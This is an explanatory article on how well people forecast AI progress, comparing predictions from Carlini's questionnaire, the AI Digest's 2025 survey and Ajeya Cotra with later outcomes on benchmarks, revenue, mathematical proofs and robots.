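Many respondents expected AI to prove no famous mathematical conjectures. By August 2026, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting. Formal proof checkers, programs that verify every step of an argument, had confirmed the results.

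Some of these results may still not count, because Carlini excludes any that a person steers. If a mathematician guided the AI towards a proof, a respondent who forecast zero could fairly call it a joint proof. But checking a finished proof isn't steering. Somebody presumably chose the questions and gave them to the AI, but if that disqualified a result, almost no AI result would count.

The respondent could also argue that the theorems AI proved that summer weren't "famous". Cotra herself calls them esoteric, and without an agreed threshold for fame, both sides could claim to be right about them. The respondent might object, less convincingly, that a counterexample refutes a conjecture instead of proving it, but AI also produced proofs.

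In April 2026, traders in a small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, gave AI a 29% chance of doing so before 2027 and a 53% chance before 2030. If they were right, nobody should have been 90% sure that the number of famous proofs would still be zero in 2030.

### Jobs, money and robots

Some of Carlini's respondents gave unemployment ranges that excluded 4%. The US rate was already close to 4% when he asked, so most of these respondents presumably expected AI to put people out of work. They could still turn out to be right, because the unemployment rate can change quickly.

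Some of the lower forecasts for competitive programming were probably wrong less than four months after Carlini published the questionnaire, because their ranges stopped short of expert level. He wrote in March 2025 that language models could already "write code at the level of expert competitive programmers".

The narrow forecasts of $300–500 billion for the value of an AI lab also look too low. In June 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 89% chance that a lab would be valued at $1 trillion or more that year. If the traders were right, the value is at least twice the top of that range. They also put the chance of advertising in ChatGPT at 98%, so respondents who thought advertising in chatbots unlikely were almost certainly wrong.

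Carlini also asked about household robots costing less than $100,000. By late 2025 companies were advertising some for well below that price, including Weave's Isaac, which folds laundry and costs about $59,000. But people still controlled some early models remotely for many tasks. Whether such robots count depends on whether the question requires them to do housework without human help or only to be available to buy.

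The forecasts that seem likely to be wrong mostly underestimated what AI can do and what AI companies are worth. Part of that pattern could be because a question can resolve yes before its deadline but usually can't resolve no until then. A survey whose questions have all reached their deadlines is a better test.

### A survey with final results

The AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, opened a forecasting survey on 30 November 2024, five days after Carlini published his questionnaire. The survey asked about the end of 2025 and closed on 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 respondents remained after the organisers filtered the data, and that all of them could skip questions.

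Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Most respondents had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish about AI.

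For five questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
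| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Added together, 702 of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, or 77%. That is remarkably close to 80%, given that in laboratory experiments people's 90% ranges usually contain the answer less than half the time. Without the revenue question, the figure is exactly 80% to the nearest whole number. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so that row's hit rate may refer to the older figure.)

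This is the best evidence against the claim that AI forecasters are generally overconfident, but it has limits. Only 35 to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones. They also forecast only a year ahead and could see the current score on every benchmark. Carlini's respondents forecast at least two years ahead, and questions about unemployment or theorems have no such starting point. Seven questions is also a small sample, and one surprising result can affect hundreds of ranges at once.

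The hit rates also give a minimum for the figure Carlini used in his own test, the largest share of ranges that any single outcome could fall inside. If 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, that share must have been at least 87%. Even for revenue, it was at least 57.7%. On competitive programming, Carlini found that it was no more than half among his respondents, although he had asked for 90% ranges, which should be wider than 80% ranges. The AI Digest's respondents therefore agreed with each other far more than his did on that question. His readers may have been a more mixed group, or his questions may have been open to more interpretations.

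Forecasters' agreement on revenue may have hidden a shared error. Their ranges may have overlapped heavily around $16 billion, and the outcome was almost twice that. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also seem to have expected revenue to double or triple within a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have taken it only to $19.2 billion.

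Forecasters were also slow to adjust, and then adjusted too far. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were somewhat too high.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings in three areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians give an average log loss of 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time.

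After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May to record the weapons question as ambiguous. Epoch AI lists it as a yes because a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the old standard. With that resolution, the question was the median respondent's only miss among the three. Carlini will face many similar choices if he resolves questions he wrote in 2024.

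Respondents' broader views of AI made little difference to their scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later.

### One expert's record

Cotra came third in the survey. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and "completely bombed" the revenue question. She had predicted about $17 billion, making almost the same large mistake as the median respondent.

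In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts for the end of that year. One was for the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The record was then about five hours. If the long-run trend continued, it would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

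Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Cotra nevertheless concluded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too low, even though it had allowed for faster progress than the trend implied. She guessed that time horizons would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

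Her forecasts for specific tasks have held up better. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. When she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence on 13 August, AI had done two of the easier five, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel, a kind of choose-your-own-adventure game, and would likely be able to make a coherent four-minute video by December. She couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

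AI had arguably managed only one of the harder tasks, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Commenters doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write such a paper itself. Cotra had mainly the mathematics in mind when she made her forecast, so she thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit.

If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, and the August count was on track for that. Yet she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Forecasters can be wrong about the pace and still look well calibrated if their probabilities allow for the error.

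Some well-known forecasters have instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

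Forecasts have been too low on revenue and hacking, and too high on public concern and, in some cases, on coding benchmarks. Moving every range upwards would not correct errors in both directions. The errors are a reason to widen ranges both upwards and downwards, at least on the kinds of question where the misses were large.

### Carlini's advice

In his March 2025 essay, Carlini argued that forecasts should allow for a wide range of outcomes. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models could do most or even all economically useful mental work better than human experts. He also wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, models were merely cheaper and better in "normal" ways. He expected something in between, but thought it was a mistake to rule out either outcome.

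Carlini offers his own record as a warning. In talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, he treated language models as fun toys with no practical use. He was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next piece of text would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. He studied these models for a living, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain his mistake.

Carlini advised people who believe in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to choose a line that would change their minds if a model crossed it. His suggestions included that models can't learn a new board game from its rules, or can't produce anything better than the text they learned from. He thought models had already partly crossed several of these lines. He considered the creation of new knowledge perhaps the last real barrier, though he admitted that it's hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different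 problems.

The proofs that AI had found by August 2026 meet that threshold on any ordinary reading. Anyone who wrote that threshold down in March 2025 should have conceded by now.

He also asks doubters to write down the *minimum* demonstration that would impress them. He says anyone would be impressed if a model settled whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science, but asks whether something less would be enough. A doubter whose minimum was P versus NP would not have had to reconsider anything when AI settled more than a dozen less famous questions.

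Such commitments have a weakness, which Carlini's discussion of chess illustrates. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, until programs did it without having any. When an AI system passes a supposed limit, it shows that the limit was wrong, but the achievement may mean less than the person who set the limit had assumed.

Carlini argues that nobody has good grounds for excluding either expert-level machines or a plateau, though a range that wide gives little guidance to a student choosing a career or a government writing a budget. Physics explains why a taller tower will never reach the moon, but no known law sets a similar limit for language models. Rapid progress can also stop for other reasons. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about 40-fold in seven years, then halved in the next five and never recovered. People who had projected moon bases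 from the early trend were wrong because funding fell.

That answers people who are certain, but it doesn't help anyone decide how likely each future is. A 5% chance of a plateau and a 40% chance call for different plans, and "possible" covers both. In the questionnaire, Carlini asked for claims that could turn out to be wrong, but almost any outcome would fit between the essay's two extremes. He does better when he gives a 70% chance that language models will beat any set of simple tasks a sceptic is confident they won't solve in the near future.

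He also said the signs of a plateau would be diminishing returns within a few years and perhaps a shortage of funding within a year or two. Neither had happened by December 2026. The technical half of his cautious story looks much weaker than it did in March 2025, but he also described the plateau as a future in which AI is a big deal without changing the future of humanity. Whether that will be true remains open, and benchmark scores and proofs can't settle it.

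The AI Digest's survey suggests that Carlini's advice is too general. Respondents' ranges for benchmark scores were about the right width, and widening them would have made the forecasts less useful. Their ranges for revenue should have been much wider.

After her miss, Cotra applied that lesson to 2026. She forecast combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Although the top of that range is five times the bottom, an investor could still learn from it that she was 80% sure revenue would at least roughly double in a year.
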